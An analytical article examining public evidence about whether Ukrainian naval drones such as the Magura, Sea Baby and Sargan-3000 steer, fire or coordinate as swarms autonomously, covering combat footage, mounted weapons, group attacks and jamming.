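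Rogynskyy argued that full autonomy would be over-engineering for Ukraine, because there aren't enough targets, and would make more sense over the long distances of the Pacific. Since he was talking to investors, his modesty is fairly believable. In September 2026, according to Geekweek's *Technologia Formuły 1 trafi na front. Ulepszy konstrukcję dronów*, he said the biggest challenge was joining all the parts into a system that can carry out specific tasks without constant human intervention. That goal is much broader than terminal homing, but it doesn't sound as if the company has reached it yet.

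The Ukrainian terms are *donavedennia* for terminal homing and *mashynnyi zir* for machine vision. No public source appears to link either term to a named system on a Magura or Sea Baby, a test of such a system, or a confirmed hit.

The Security Service's claims about the Sea Baby don't show whether it steers itself in the last few hundred metres. The automatic target capture that Dee reports is for the machine gun, not the steering. At the unveiling in October 2025, Brigadier General Lukashevych listed friend-or-foe targeting, small attack drones and self-destruct systems, according to the Associated Press report in Castanet's *Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone it says can strike anywhere*. He didn't list terminal homing, though it would have fitted there. The service might have kept it secret, since a Russian captain who knew about it would rely less on jamming. Military Times's unsourced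 claim of autonomy under jamming is too vague to settle the question.

Izvestia's *Дистанционный смотритель* (2026) reports that the Russian company Aviron sells a similar product, an autopilot for drone boats with a "kamikaze" mode. Its director explained that the operator enters a route and the autopilot brings the boat to a given point, but he didn't mention a camera that follows a ship. The "kamikaze" mode may therefore only steer the boat to a final waypoint set at the target's position. A boat like that could ram a pier, but a moving ship would have left the point before the boat arrived.

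The strongest hint from a Ukrainian crew that the final run is sometimes automated is still the Magura pilot's remark to CNN that it is "often" manual. He may have meant that a few boats home in on their targets by themselves, or that the autopilot sometimes holds a straight line towards a stationary target.

Some Ukrainian team has probably tried target lock on a boat, since the technology is cheap, the modules exist, and crews have lost their link when they most needed it. It is unknown whether such a boat has ever hit a ship in combat, and the evidence falls well short of showing that Ukraine's boats routinely home in on targets on their own.

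### What attack footage can show

Nobody has published a test, so people try to work out from combat videos who was steering. For example, military intelligence released three minutes of edited footage of the February 2024 attack on the *Tsezar Kunikov*. Kyiv Post describes at least six boats coming within 100 metres of the ship. Some zigzag, and one clip ends with the boat's bow less than 10 metres from the ship's hull.

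A boat at top speed covers 10 metres in under half a second. The explosion would have destroyed any recording on board, so the boat must have transmitted the picture before then, and the link was probably working almost until impact. This makes it less likely that jamming had cut the boat off and forced it to finish the attack alone.

Such footage doesn't prove that a pilot was steering, though. The crew may still receive video when their commands no longer reach the boat, or they may have working controls and let the boat home in by itself. The intercepted FPV drone, for example, was sending video while it flew itself to the target.

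Zigzags and late swerves suggest a pilot, particularly if they come when the ship opens fire, but they can have other causes. A programmer can add zigzags to an approach, and a boat will also swerve if its lock jumps from the ship's bow to the bridge or if it hits a wave at an angle. Pilots react late and overcorrect, whereas software tends to repeat the same small corrections, so it might be possible to tell them apart over many attacks, though not from one edited clip.

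Kyiv Post also reports that a boat later in the video aimed at superstructure that an earlier hit had already destroyed. A person might choose that spot because a second charge does more damage there, but the damage was amidships, where software following the outline of the whole ship would probably steer too. A hit on existing damage near the stern would be much better evidence of human judgement, although a person could have marked the spot and let the boat steer itself there.

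Video evidence of terminal homing would have to rule out both a pilot steering the boat and a boat just holding its course. The crew's screen would have to show the link failing several hundred metres from the target, while a camera on another boat or an aerial drone showed the target ship turning and the boat turning to follow it. A few such attacks would be convincing. On-screen text like that in the FPV video would also help, but the services can easily crop it out.

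### Two merchant ships off Bulgaria

On 6 October 2026, drones hit two merchant ships, the *Alfa Watan* and the *Able*, about 112 km off the Bulgarian coast, according to Kyiv Independent's *Drones strike merchant vessels in Black Sea off Bulgaria and Ukraine*. The *Alfa Watan* sank. Software engineer Martin Kuvandzhiev then told Bulgarian television that the accuracy of the strikes might be a sign that the drones used artificial intelligence, according to Fakti.bg. He stressed that nobody had officially confirmed this, and he offered no specific evidence about the drones.

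He may be right, but accuracy is poor evidence for it, because a skilled pilot would be just as accurate. Merchant ships are large, usually hold a steady course and rarely shoot back, and Ukrainian pilots have hit warships that were turning and firing at the drones.

Some invented numbers show how little two hits can tell us. Say that an attack by drones with terminal homing succeeds 80% of the time and one by piloted drones 70% of the time, and that before the attack there was a 10% chance that the drones had homing. Two successes out of two multiply the odds by

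(0.8 ÷ 0.7)² = 1.31,

which raises the chance from 10% to about 13%. Accuracy would be strong evidence only if pilots nearly always missed, and they don't.

It is also unclear how accurate the attackers were, because nobody has said how many drones they launched. Hits on merchant ships had become common by then. *Bulgaria searches for crew after drones hit 2 ships in Black Sea* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Turkey's Chamber of Maritime Commerce counted 226 attacks on civilian and commercial vessels in the Black Sea since February 2022, most of them in 2026. With so many attacks, two ships being hit in one night needs no special explanation.

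The same article quotes Bulgaria's prime minister as saying the crews confirmed attacks by both sea and air drones. If an aerial drone did most of the damage, the case has little to do with sea drones.

Even if the drones used artificial intelligence, they may not have been Ukrainian. President Zelensky blamed Russia, and Bulgaria's defence minister said his government could not confirm whether the drones were Russian or Ukrainian, according to The Insider's *Bulgaria summons Russian ambassador after fourth attack on merchant ships*. A week later, drones hit two more merchant ships off Bulgaria, including the *Chelsea 3*, which three drones struck. Bulgaria again did not directly accuse Russia, according to *Cargo ship sinks in drone attack off Bulgaria, leaving 11 sailors missing* (2026).

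Wreckage would be far better evidence of who steers the last few hundred metres than further hits would. Finding a camera wired to a processor that can run recognition software would make Kuvandzhiev's idea plausible, and the program could show whether the drone held a course, followed a ship already marked for it or chose one itself.

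## Guns, missiles and aerial drones carried by the boats

A weapon can be more or less automatic than the boat that carries it. Nobody has publicly shown a Magura steering itself into a moving ship, but if Ukraine's claims are right, missiles fired from Maguras have steered themselves into helicopters and fighter jets. One version of the 2025 Sea Baby, by contrast, carries ten Grad rockets, which have no guidance.

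| Weapon | Who finds the target | Who aims | Who fires | What happens after firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | The crew, perhaps with recognition software | An operator, or software once it has a target | Probably the operator | The bullets fly unguided, but the next burst can be corrected |
| Heat-seeking missile | The crew, by camera | The crew brings the target into the missile's view | Probably the operator | The missile steers itself |
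| Small attack drone | The crew | The drone's pilot | The crew launches it | The pilot usually flies it into the target |
| Grad rocket | The crew, usually in advance | The crew points the launcher | Probably the operator | Nothing can correct its course |

"Probably" is there because public sources rarely mention who presses the button.

### Stabilising, tracking and firing

Shooting a machine gun from a small boat involves three separate functions, and engineers can automate any one of them without the others.

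Stabilising keeps the barrel pointing the same way while the boat rolls. Gyroscopes measure how the mount is turning, and motors turn it back by the same amount. Without this, a tilt of just one degree would move the shots by

400 m × tan 1° ≈ 7 m

at a range of 400 metres, which is about the length of Sargan-3000. Naval News' *Ukraine unveils Sea Baby USV armed with rockets and machine gun* considers gun mounts a valuable addition to drone boats provided they are stabilised. Stabilising requires no information about the target.

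Tracking keeps the gun on a particular object. It uses a target lock, as terminal homing does, and a ballistic computer that calculates how far ahead of the object to aim. A heavy machine-gun bullet takes roughly a second to travel 700 metres. In that time, a helicopter crossing at 200 km/h moves about 56 metres, about three times the length of an Mi-8's fuselage.

Firing is technically the easiest step to automate, since a program could fire a burst whenever the tracker had a steady lock. But automatic tracking also makes it more practical to leave firing to a person. If an operator followed that helicopter by joystick with a half-second delay, the gun would point about 28 metres behind it. If software on the boat does the tracking, the operator's command to fire still arrives late, but the gun is pointing in the right direction. Automatic tracking is therefore useful on a remotely controlled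 boat, and isn't evidence that the gun fires by itself.

### The Sea Baby's two guns

On the night of 5–6 December 2024, Sea Babies with machine guns fired at Russian helicopters and patrol boats near the Crimean bridge. The SBU claimed that intercepted radio messages pointed to dead and wounded aboard the helicopters, which The War Zone could not immediately verify when it published *Ukraine’s Drone Boats Are Now Shooting Machine Guns At Russian Helicopters, Boats*. The SBU's video shows a targeting reticle and a screen layout like those of remote weapon stations on ships and ground vehicles. Militarnyi's *Naval drones with machine guns attack Russian aviation near Kerch* also describes the gun as remote-controlled.

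The SBU unveiled a new gun mount in October 2025. According to the defence publication FW-MAG, it combines target detection, recognition and automatic tracking with a ballistic computer, whereas the December 2024 gun had much simpler sights and could not detect or track targets autonomously. But the SBU had already advertised the older gun as having "ballistic programs for automatic targeting and auto-acquisition" in *SSU maritime drones target russian helicopters and aircraft*. Either the SBU exaggerated in 2024 or FW-MAG underrates the older gun. FW-MAG doesn't explain the basis for its comparison.

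The claim about the new mount also changes in translation. The SBU's English statement has "auto-capture", ArmyInform's *Sea Baby with a 10-round Grad launcher* (2025) has "automatic target-locking", and Militarnyi's *SSU Presents New Generation of Sea Baby Naval Drones* (2025) has "automatic target acquisition". Locking usually means following an object that someone has already marked, while acquisition can mean finding it in the first place. "Capture" looks like a literal translation of *zakhoplennia*, the usual Ukrainian word for a lock, so the more modest reading is probably right. (Reports don't even agree on the gun's calibre, which is 12.7 mm in Naval News and FW-MAG but 14.5 mm in Dee's report.)

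None of these accounts says that the mount fires by itself. Naval News calls it remote-controlled, and FW-MAG says the boat is still piloted over a satellite link. Most likely, software suggests and tracks targets while an operator decides when to shoot.

Ukraine may have automated its guns further on land. In October 2026 it was installing gun turrets around Kyiv to shoot down Russian attack drones, and a presidential adviser said artificial intelligence controlled their machine guns, according to UA.News' *The Navy showed how the Sargan 3000 maritime drone took down* (2026). It is unclear from that description whether a person approves each burst. Automatic fire would also be easier to justify there than at sea. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so there are few innocent aircraft over Kyiv to hit by mistake, while a gun that shoots at boats might hit a fisherman.

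### Missiles that steer themselves

Maguras have carried two kinds of short-range missile, the Soviet-designed R-73 and the American AIM-9 Sidewinder. Both were designed for fighter aircraft, and both home on heat:

1. The crew finds an aircraft and manoeuvres the boat.
2. An infrared sensor in the missile's nose picks up the heat of the aircraft.
3. Someone, or in principle a program, launches the missile.
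4. The sensor keeps following the heat, and the missile turns its fins to steer towards it.

Once launched, the missile needs no link to the crew or the boat. A missile averaging 500 metres per second would reach a target 3 km away in six seconds, and jamming the satellite link during that time would not affect it.

The crew also cannot control what the missile hits after launch. If several aircraft are close together, or one drops flares, the missile may follow a heat source other than the one the crew intended. Still, it resembles the homing torpedo in the American definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person has normally selected the target before launch.

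On 31 December 2024 Group 13 set out to hunt aircraft with Magura V5s near Cape Tarkhankut in Crimea. Its commander recalled up to three helicopters nearby at one point. Once the crew saw a helicopter on the camera, he said, it took "just a minute to get into a favourable position and strike" (Romanenko, 2025, *Defence Intelligence reveals details of Ukraine's historic destruction of two Russian helicopters*). According to Kyiv Post (2025), the boat's operator targeted the first Mi-8. Neither account says explicitly who ordered the launch, but both describe people finding the helicopter and positioning the boat, and neither mentions software that selects targets.

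On the day of the attack, Ukrainian military intelligence said it had destroyed one Mi-8 helicopter and damaged another, according to Rozouvan in *Ukraine says Magura V5 USV downed Russian Mi-8 helicopter with adapted AAM*. Russian military bloggers then wrote that Russia had lost two, and on 2 January the agency raised its claim to two destroyed and one damaged. The bloggers' posts make the second loss more credible, since they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

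The claim about fighter jets also changed. Early reports, including one from Ukraine's military intelligence agency, said an R-73 missile shot down one Su-30 on 2 May 2025. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of the agency, told The War Zone that AIM-9 missiles had shot down two jets (*Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats*, 2025). He said the agency had used three Magura V7s, two of which fired. There is a video of the first shoot-down, but Budanov said there was none of the second. Janes found that Russian sources on Telegram corroborated the first loss, about 50 km west of Novorossiysk, but it attributes the second, over Crimea, only to reports.

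Budanov's published account doesn't cover who decided to fire. He said the missiles were AIM-9Xs, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Magura V7 Drones Used AIM-9X Missiles to Destroy Russian Su-30 Jet* (2025). Like the R-73, the AIM-9X can lock onto targets far to the side, so the boat may have needed to turn less than it would have with the older AIM-9M, which has a sensor with a narrow view. The War Zone had earlier assumed that the missiles were AIM-9Ms and reasoned that the boat would have to point at the aircraft unless its launcher could turn, which would have given the crew or an autopilot an extra job before launch.

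Jets leave less time for any of this. Suppose the missile can reach 5 km and a jet flies straight over the boat at 900 km/h, or 250 metres per second. The jet is within range for

10,000 m ÷ 250 m/s = 40 seconds.

That is enough for an alert operator, but the crew has to spot the jet early. Software that scans the sky and warns the crew would help, even if a person always fired the weapon.

### Attack drones on a cable

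The first claimed strikes on Russian air defences by attack drones launched from a Ukrainian boat took place on 6 January 2025. A government agency said the drones hit three air-defence systems in the occupied part of the Kherson region, but the Kyiv Independent could not establish the damage, according to Gyori's *Ukrainian naval drone-launched FPV drones hit Russian air defenses in world first*.

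The reported location of one strike supports the claim about the launch. According to Euromaidan Press' *Historic first* (2025), a Russian source placed the strike near a village 6 km from the sea and about 70 km behind Russian lines, too far for an ordinary FPV drone launched from Ukrainian territory. The navy had not confirmed the details when the article appeared.

The Sea Baby can now carry six to eight such drones in side compartments, Military Times reports, citing Russian accounts published by Forbes. Some trail a fibre-optic cable, a hair-thin glass thread that unwinds from a spool in flight. The cable carries video and commands as light, so there is no radio signal for Russia to jam. Boats carrying drones of this kind have struck the ports of Tuapse and Novorossiysk, according to the same article.

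Unlike terminal homing, a fibre-optic cable deals with jamming by keeping the pilot in control of the aerial drone until impact. However, the cable runs only between the drone and the boat. If the pilot is on shore, the signal must first cross the satellite link to the boat, and jamming that link would cut off the drone too. The cable therefore protects only the last few kilometres, although these are likely to be the most heavily jammed.

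The satellite link's usual delay also makes moving targets hard to hit, because a drone flying at 100 km/h travels 14 metres in half a second. Most of the publicised targets, such as ports, gas platforms and parked air-defence vehicles, were stationary.

Boats also launch interceptor drones against Shaheds. Ukraine announced the first success of this kind in April 2026, according to *Ucraina transformă bărcile, avioanele și roboții în lansatoare de drone*, an article on the Romanian news site Realitatea. *Ukrainian Navy personnel launch STING interceptor from Sargan 3000 naval drone*, a Censor.NET report, describes a video the navy released in October of another success, by a Sting interceptor launched from a Sargan-3000. The report credits navy personnel with the launch but doesn't mention how the interceptor found the Shahed. The makers of the Katran's interceptors claim that those can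 detect targets by themselves, which, if true, may make them the most autonomous machines on a Katran mission.

One boat landed a four-wheeled ground robot armed with a machine gun on an occupied peninsula. TSN's summary of the New York Times report calls this the first fully robotic amphibious operation and also describes the vehicle as remotely controlled.

### The Sargan-3000's fight in September 2026

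TechRadar repeated its "autonomous" headline the next day above a second article on the fight, Udinmwen (2026), *Ukraine's Sargan-3000 turned a remote weapon turret into the key weapon*. Both headlines contradicted the word "autonomous" by crediting the victory to a "remote weapon turret". The War Zone was more careful in its headline for Altman and Ellis-Jones (2026), *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat*, which left out "autonomous" and added "Claimed By Ukraine".

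The navy said military intelligence units found the Russian boat and the Sargan-3000 then attacked it with a 12.7 mm gun, according to NV's *Ukraine's Sargan destroys Russian drone boat in first-ever naval drone battle* (2026). *The first USV duel* (2026), an analysis on the defence site Warsight, instead says the Sargan detected the Russian boat, and leaves open whether the two met by chance. It cites the same navy announcement as NV, so this is probably a loose paraphrase, not a separate account. The difference matters because a boat that finds its own opponent does much more than one that people send to a known target.

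The video lasts 81 seconds and switches to aerial footage after about 30, according to DonanımHaber's *Karadeniz’de tarihte bir ilk yaşandı*. So at least one aircraft, presumably a drone, was also filming and could have helped guide the Sargan to its target. The Turkish site adds that the Sargan can send video, position data and target information to its operators in real time, which a remote gunner would need.

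The navy calls the turret "automatic", a word almost as ambiguous as "autonomous", since every machine gun is automatic in the sense that it reloads itself. The turret's name, Protector RWS, is a better clue to how it is controlled, because RWS stands for "remote weapon station". The Norwegian company Kongsberg sells a well-known family of these stations under the Protector name and, according to TSN, has begun working with the Sargan's maker. *Sea drone vs. air drone* (Vivdych, 2026) described a Sargan turret's downing of a Shahed in October as "operator against operator", with the Russian drone steered by radio and the Ukrainian gun by remote control.

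A remote weapon station may still have tracking software, and the video doesn't rule it out. Nobody outside the Ukrainian forces has confirmed the time or place of the fight, who fired, or whether software kept the gun on target. The state of the Russian boat is also unclear. "Battle" and "duel" suggest that it fought back, but neither NV nor Tom's Hardware mentions return fire, and it may have lost its own link by then. Tom's Hardware describes the boat in the video sinking nose first, while DonanımHaber describes it sinking stern first.

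The navy released footage of a second such fight in November 2026. The Sargan chased a Russian drone boat, disabled it with gunfire and then destroyed it, according to LB.ua. BlackSeaNews, in *Морський дрон Sargan 3000 знищив другий російський МБеК* (2026), again calls the gun an "automatic turret", but says the navy's operators found and destroyed the boat in the dark.

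## Attacks by several boats

The Sargan faced its opponents one at a time, but Ukraine's drone boats have attacked in groups when they have sunk large warships. News reports usually call such a group a swarm. Engineers use that word for machines that exchange data and divide tasks among themselves. In these attacks, a person directs each boat instead, and the operators agree on which boat goes first and which side of the ship to hit.

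Boats attacking together are a swarm only if the boats themselves, rather than their remote crews, share information and divide the work. This is hard to judge from outside, because boats controlled by well-drilled crews would look much like a swarm to the sailors under attack.

Officials and analysts also disagree about what "swarm" means. According to Rozouvan, in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, defined swarming as AI-enabled software that coordinates several drones against a target at the same time without an operator's involvement. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, gives a looser definition that covers any technology that lets one operator control several platforms. Kyiv Post writes that the boats should "hunt in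 packs or swarms", apparently treating the two as the same.

Exchanging data isn't enough to pass the strict test. The Magura V5's manufacturer says the boat communicates by satellite or by mesh radio with a repeater in the air (Altman, 2024, *Ukraine Sinks Russian Navy Missile Corvette In Drone Boat Attack*). Every radio in a mesh network can pass on messages for the others, so Maguras may well send each other data, but they may only be relaying a pilot's video and commands. The Royal Navy used a mesh network with a combat record in Ukraine this way in an August 2026 trial. Operators took control of drones over the network, which could find another route if a relay failed (Royal Navy, 2026).

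Better evidence that the boats divide the work would be:

- software on a captured boat that assigns targets or directions of attack to other boats;
- a test in which the crews disconnect, one boat drops out and another takes over its task;
- radio recordings in which one boat transmits and the others then change course, although their pilots have sent no commands.

Seeing fewer pilots than boats would be weaker evidence that the boats were coordinating with each other, because somebody could mark a ship for several boats and each could then home in on it without contacting the others.

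### The *Ivanovets*

Group 13 attacked the missile boat *Ivanovets* near Lake Donuzlav, an inlet in western Crimea, on the night of 31 January 2024. One of the pilots told Ataman and colleagues that the unit used ten Maguras and that six hit. Altman goes through the 128-second video that military intelligence released:

1. The first boat approaches on the ship's right side while the ship is moving, turns sharply left and explodes at the stern.
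2. A second boat zigzags through gunfire and hits the stern on the left side.
3. Another hits the left side around the middle, where an earlier explosion has already torn a large gash.
4. The ship sinks stern first.

Altman counted three hits in the video, and a Russian Telegram channel also reported three, while Budanov claimed six. The gash suggests that the video is incomplete. If neither hit on the stern caused it, the editors must have left out at least one more hit. The clips may therefore not show the full sequence of the attack.

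The first hit was probably the most important, because an undamaged ship could flee at high speed. An analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute gives the Magura an advantage of about six knots over ships of this class. With that advantage, a boat 1 km behind would need over five minutes to catch up, under fire throughout. Altman puts the ship's top speed at up to 41 knots, which would cut the advantage to one knot and lengthen the chase to more than half an hour. Once a hit had slowed the ship, the boats behind could easily catch it and choose their angle of attack.

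According to the institute's analysis, the boats also appeared to dodge the gunfire by "chasing splashes", which means steering towards where the last shells landed, because a gunner who misses corrects his aim away from that spot. Naval officers used the tactic in the Second World War. A pilot can do it by eye, without regard to the other boats.

The analysis assumes that the fight took place inside the lake, which is about six nautical miles across at its widest. Budanov's statement places the ship "on the raid of Lake Donuzlav", and "raid" is probably a literal translation of *reid*, the Ukrainian word for a roadstead, an anchorage outside a harbour. If so, the *Ivanovets* had more room to escape than the analysis assumes, and its failure to escape needs another explanation. In *Lessons for the U.S. Navy from the Sinking of Russian Ship*, Wills calls the attackers a swarm but attributes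 the result more to Russian failures than to the drones. A ship that defended itself badly would have been easier to sink with little coordination of any kind.

### The *Sergey Kotov*

Five weeks later Group 13 caught the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov* near the Kerch Strait. Its commander told Ukrainska Pravda and other journalists that five boats first immobilised the ship and then sank it. The most detailed order of events comes from Oleh Katkov, editor-in-chief of the Ukrainian publication Defence Express, in Espreso TV's *Pack attack*:

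1. The first boat hit the engine room, so the ship could not get away.
2. Boats then attacked from the left and right in turn.
3. Two boats hit the same place one after the other. The first opened the hull and the second widened the hole.

Katkov was an outside analyst, and Espreso TV doesn't report how he knew this. The published video supports part of his account. *Ukrainian Drone Boats Sink Russian Navy Patrol Ship* (Newdick, 2024) describes one boat striking the hull and others then appearing to aim for the hole. Military intelligence reported damage to the stern, the right side and the left side. If all five boats hit, at least two must have struck the same area.

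Describing his tactics in Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *The first drone is a “bully”* (2024), the commander compared the first boat to a bully who just has to start a fight, and said it didn't matter where that boat hit. This fits poorly with a plan that depends on reaching the engine room first. Perhaps crews prefer to hit the engines but will settle for any hit that causes damage and confusion.

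Two hits in one place may also be less deliberate than they look. Divide both sides of a 94-metre ship into 10-metre stretches, which makes about 19, and let five boats hit at random. The chance that at least two of them land in the same stretch is

1 − (18 × 17 × 16 × 15) ÷ 19⁴ ≈ 44%.

Crews probably aim at existing holes. Newdick had seen the tactic before, and an unverified Russian account also describes it in the sinking of the *Tsezar Kunikov*, so luck is a less convincing explanation for the whole series. A single sighting would show little, and it certainly wouldn't show that the boats sent each other the hole's location.

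### Why conversation is enough

The commander told Solohub through an interpreter in December 2025, "In our missions, we work in flocks if we're talking about an open sea," and gave the hunt for the *Sergey Kotov* as an example. Without the original recording this is a guess, but the Ukrainian word was probably *zghraia*, which can mean a flock of birds or a pack of wolves, rather than *rii*, which is used for a swarm of bees or of self-coordinating drones. Either way, "flock" doesn't imply anything about the boats' software.

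Military intelligence also published what it described as an intercepted call by the Russian commander of the ship's brigade. According to Ukrainian News Agency's *We fought with 5 unmanned boats for 40 minutes*, he said that five uncrewed boats attacked at 00:50 and that he didn't know how the crew had fought them for 40 minutes. Ukraine chose what to release, and the speaker seems to be repeating what others told him. If the timing is roughly right, the attack averaged one boat every eight minutes.

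That is a long time for people who can talk to each other. A crew could run such an attack like this:

1. The person in charge sends in one pilot and tells the rest to keep their boats at a distance.
2. The first boat explodes. The other pilots see on their screens whether the ship is slowing down and where it is burning.
3. The person in charge says something like "left side, behind the funnel" to the next pilot.
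4. If that boat misses or the Russians sink it, another pilot gets the same instruction.

Even with a one-second satellite delay, the boats would have ample time to respond. No pilot has publicly described such a conversation, so these steps are an inference. They explain every feature of the attack, including the hit that slowed the ship, the alternating sides and the second strike on a hole, and the crews have everything needed to carry them out. A source in military intelligence told Kyiv Post that operators remotely controlled the boats that sank the ship.

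The most swarm-like behaviour on record is the sacrifice of a lead boat to clear a harbour barrier. By the commander's account, the operator judges that the lead boat cannot pass and orders it to detonate. In a swarm, the boat's own software would detect the barrier and trigger the explosion, and the other boats would find the gap themselves. People can also decide that no sacrifice is necessary. In Vuzka Bay in Crimea, the boats jumped over a line of buoys and destroyed several Russian speedboats at their berths.

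Ukrainska Pravda uses the word "swarms" for one development, Group 13's tactics for fighting off Russian aircraft with groups of "multi-purpose drones", some of them armed with guns or missiles. The boats in such a group do different jobs, but people assign most of those jobs in the workshop, when they decide which boat gets the missiles.

### Five boats with a 30% chance each

Groups succeed more often than single boats even if nobody coordinates them at all. Suppose that each boat has a 30% chance of hitting, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all five miss is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times, so the chance of at least one hit is

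1 − 0.7⁵ = 1 − 0.168 = 83%.

In this example, neither the boats nor their pilots exchange data, so a high success rate for groups is not evidence of a swarm.

| Boats sent | Chance of at least one hit | Chance of at least three hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | none |
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 16% |
| 10 | 97% | 62% |

One hit may not sink a warship, so the last column matters. Katkov estimated that sinking a ship like the *Sergey Kotov* takes five boats. If each boat had a 30% chance of hitting, all five would hit in about one attack in 400, so either each boat's chances that night must have been much better or some of the boats missed.

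The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that one boat's result doesn't affect another's. If the first hit slows the ship, the later boats have an easier target. If their chance of hitting doubles to 60% after the first hit and the boats attack one at a time, the chance of at least one hit stays at 83%, but the chance of three or more rises from 16% to 44%. This doesn't require the boats to communicate, because each pilot can see the slower ship on the screen.

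Problems that affect every boat at once reduce the benefit of sending several. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a satellite outage stops every boat, and that each boat otherwise has a 37.5% chance of hitting. Each boat still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of at least one hit falls to 72%, and sending more boats would not reduce the risk of an outage.

Boats that arrive together can be harder to stop because, as the institute's analysis points out, one machine gun can't fire at several boats at once. A boat doing 42 knots crosses the last 1,000 metres in 46 seconds. If a gun needs 20 seconds to destroy a boat (an invented figure), it can stop two out of five that arrive together, but all five if they come a minute apart. Crews can coordinate the boats' arrival with a clock and a radio, but this is difficult after a long crossing, because a 1% difference in speed separates two boats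 by more than four minutes over 7.4 hours. Pavlenko told Janes that Russia launches hundreds of aerial drones at the same time, but that after 200 km they no longer arrive together. Boats, however, can stop and regroup near the target.

### How "likely" became "can"

The American naval analyst Bryan Clark wrote in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that about three to five Maguras "likely" move autonomously to a place near the target, where operators can wait for the right conditions and then attack from several angles. *Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, credits IEEE Spectrum for its story but makes a stronger claim.

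| | Clark | DeepLearning.AI |
|---|---|---|
| How certain is it? | "likely" | "can" |
| What do the boats do by themselves? | Travel to a place near the target | "surround target vessels" |
| What do people do? | Wait, then attack using remote control and video | Detonate the boats |
| What about the Sea Baby? | "likely remotely controlled" | "likely shares" the Magura's autonomous navigation |

Clark's version needs little more than an autopilot on each boat and a list of waypoints. To surround a moving ship by themselves, the boats would have to find it, track it and take up different positions around it, and they would probably have to exchange data to avoid bunching up. The phrase about several angles may have become "surround", and "autonomously" may have been carried over from the sentence before.

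The newsletter also mentions a laptop-sized control console, which Clark's article doesn't, so it had at least one other source. The stronger claim could have come from that source, but the newsletter cites no test, crew or official for it. Clark's "likely" was already an analyst's inference. A reader who found both articles might count two sources for autonomous group behaviour, but the only one is Clark's article, in which people carry out the attack.

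The newsletter's author probably meant no harm by leaving out "likely", which is an easy word to cut from a short summary. The author even welcomes the fact that people still decide when to detonate.

A 2026 article in Georgetown Security Studies Review reached the opposite conclusion. It states that these systems "are not fully autonomous" and that "swarming" in practice means several platforms that people operate in coordinated networks. It credits the boats' success to satellite links, numbers and integration with other forces. The article draws on published accounts rather than captured boats, so it can't rule out a secret program. Its title calls the boats both a swarm and autonomous, which shows why headlines are poor evidence.

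Pavlenko's view carries more weight because he is Ukraine's electronic-warfare chief. He told Janes in July that swarming software exists but is "not combat proven yet". He was talking mainly about Russian aerial drones, but he would probably not have said this if Ukrainian boats had been fighting as a swarm since early 2024.

Swarming boats are plausibly within technical reach. In a proposal for the defence of Taiwan, Clark describes drones that coordinate over local radio networks when jamming cuts them off from shore. They would avoid all hitting the same ship and would target the largest ships first. He calls this simple collaboration "routine in today's drones". But an invasion fleet has dozens of ships to divide among the drones, while Group 13 has usually been hunting one. A single target leaves much less for software to allocate, and the crews have often wanted several boats to hit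 the same ship in the same place.

### One person, several boats

In an arrangement between the pack and the swarm, one person directs several boats while software handles the routine steering. Ukraine has a strong reason to want this, because most cheap uncrewed platforms still need one operator each, according to a guest commentary published by RUSI. The commentary describes this as a constraint that Ukraine's success has exposed. Swarms in the looser, one-operator sense have appeared in live-fire trials but not on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, according to RUSI's article on British plans.

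The closest projects and trials in 2026 don't establish that one operator can control several boats in an attack. In April, several companies in Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology cluster, were working on a system to let one operator control several drones, but these were aerial interceptors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026). The Royal Navy's participants worked with video from several drones at once, but this doesn't mean that any of them steered more than one. The Ukrainian navy demonstrated a strike by three drones, in which one strikes, one suppresses the enemy and one finds and kills, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Navy just showed the Barracuda sea drone leading a three-drone strike*. "Leading" could simply mean that the Barracuda boat is the main platform, and the division of roles doesn't show how many people controlled the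 drones.

One person could probably manage several boats during a crossing, when each needs only an occasional look at the map. One person might also manage an attack spread over 40 minutes, by steering the boats in one at a time while the others circled on autopilot. The five boats that sank the *Sergey Kotov* therefore did not necessarily have five pilots. If five boats arrived together, each would cover its last 500 metres in 23 seconds, so a single operator would have to mark the ship on each boat's screen and let the boats steer themselves in. That requires terminal homing, which nobody has publicly shown on a Ukrainian boat.

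## How jamming pushes decisions onto the boat

A crew can direct its boats only while its commands reach them. Russia tries to block those commands by jamming, which means transmitting radio noise on the frequencies that a receiver uses. A boat that loses contact with its crew follows the instructions already in its software. How much it can still do depends on which signals it has lost.

### The link and the position

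If the satellite link fails, the operators can't see what lies ahead of the boat, approve an attack or call one off. The autopilot can still follow its stored route, because satellite navigation uses a separate, one-way signal.

GPS satellites transmit from about 20,000 km up, and their signal is so faint at sea level that even a small jammer can block it for kilometres around. Spoofing uses counterfeit signals to make the receiver calculate a false position. Crews can easily notice jamming because the receiver shows that it has no fix, but after good spoofing the map on their screen may look normal.

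| Command link | Satellite navigation | What still works | What the boat loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | No signal | A pilot can steer by camera and compass | Automatic route-following, unless the boat can fix its position another way |
| Works | False signal | A pilot can steer, after noticing that the picture and the map disagree | A reliable track, because the autopilot follows the wrong one |
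| Fails | Works | The autopilot can follow a route | Any human choice, approval or cancellation |
| Fails | No signal or a false one | The boat can hold a compass heading, and perhaps follow a ship that someone has already marked | Nearly everything else |

Interference with GPS may also weaken a boat's Starlink link, because the terminal normally uses GPS to work out where the satellites are.

Group 13's commander told Ukrainska Pravda and other outlets that Russia protects its facilities with electronic warfare, a term that covers both jamming and spoofing. The gas platforms that the Black Sea Legion raided in September 2025 had jamming equipment. The waters off Novorossiysk also have a history of spoofing. In June 2017, GPS receivers on at least 20 ships there placed them at an airport some 30 km away.

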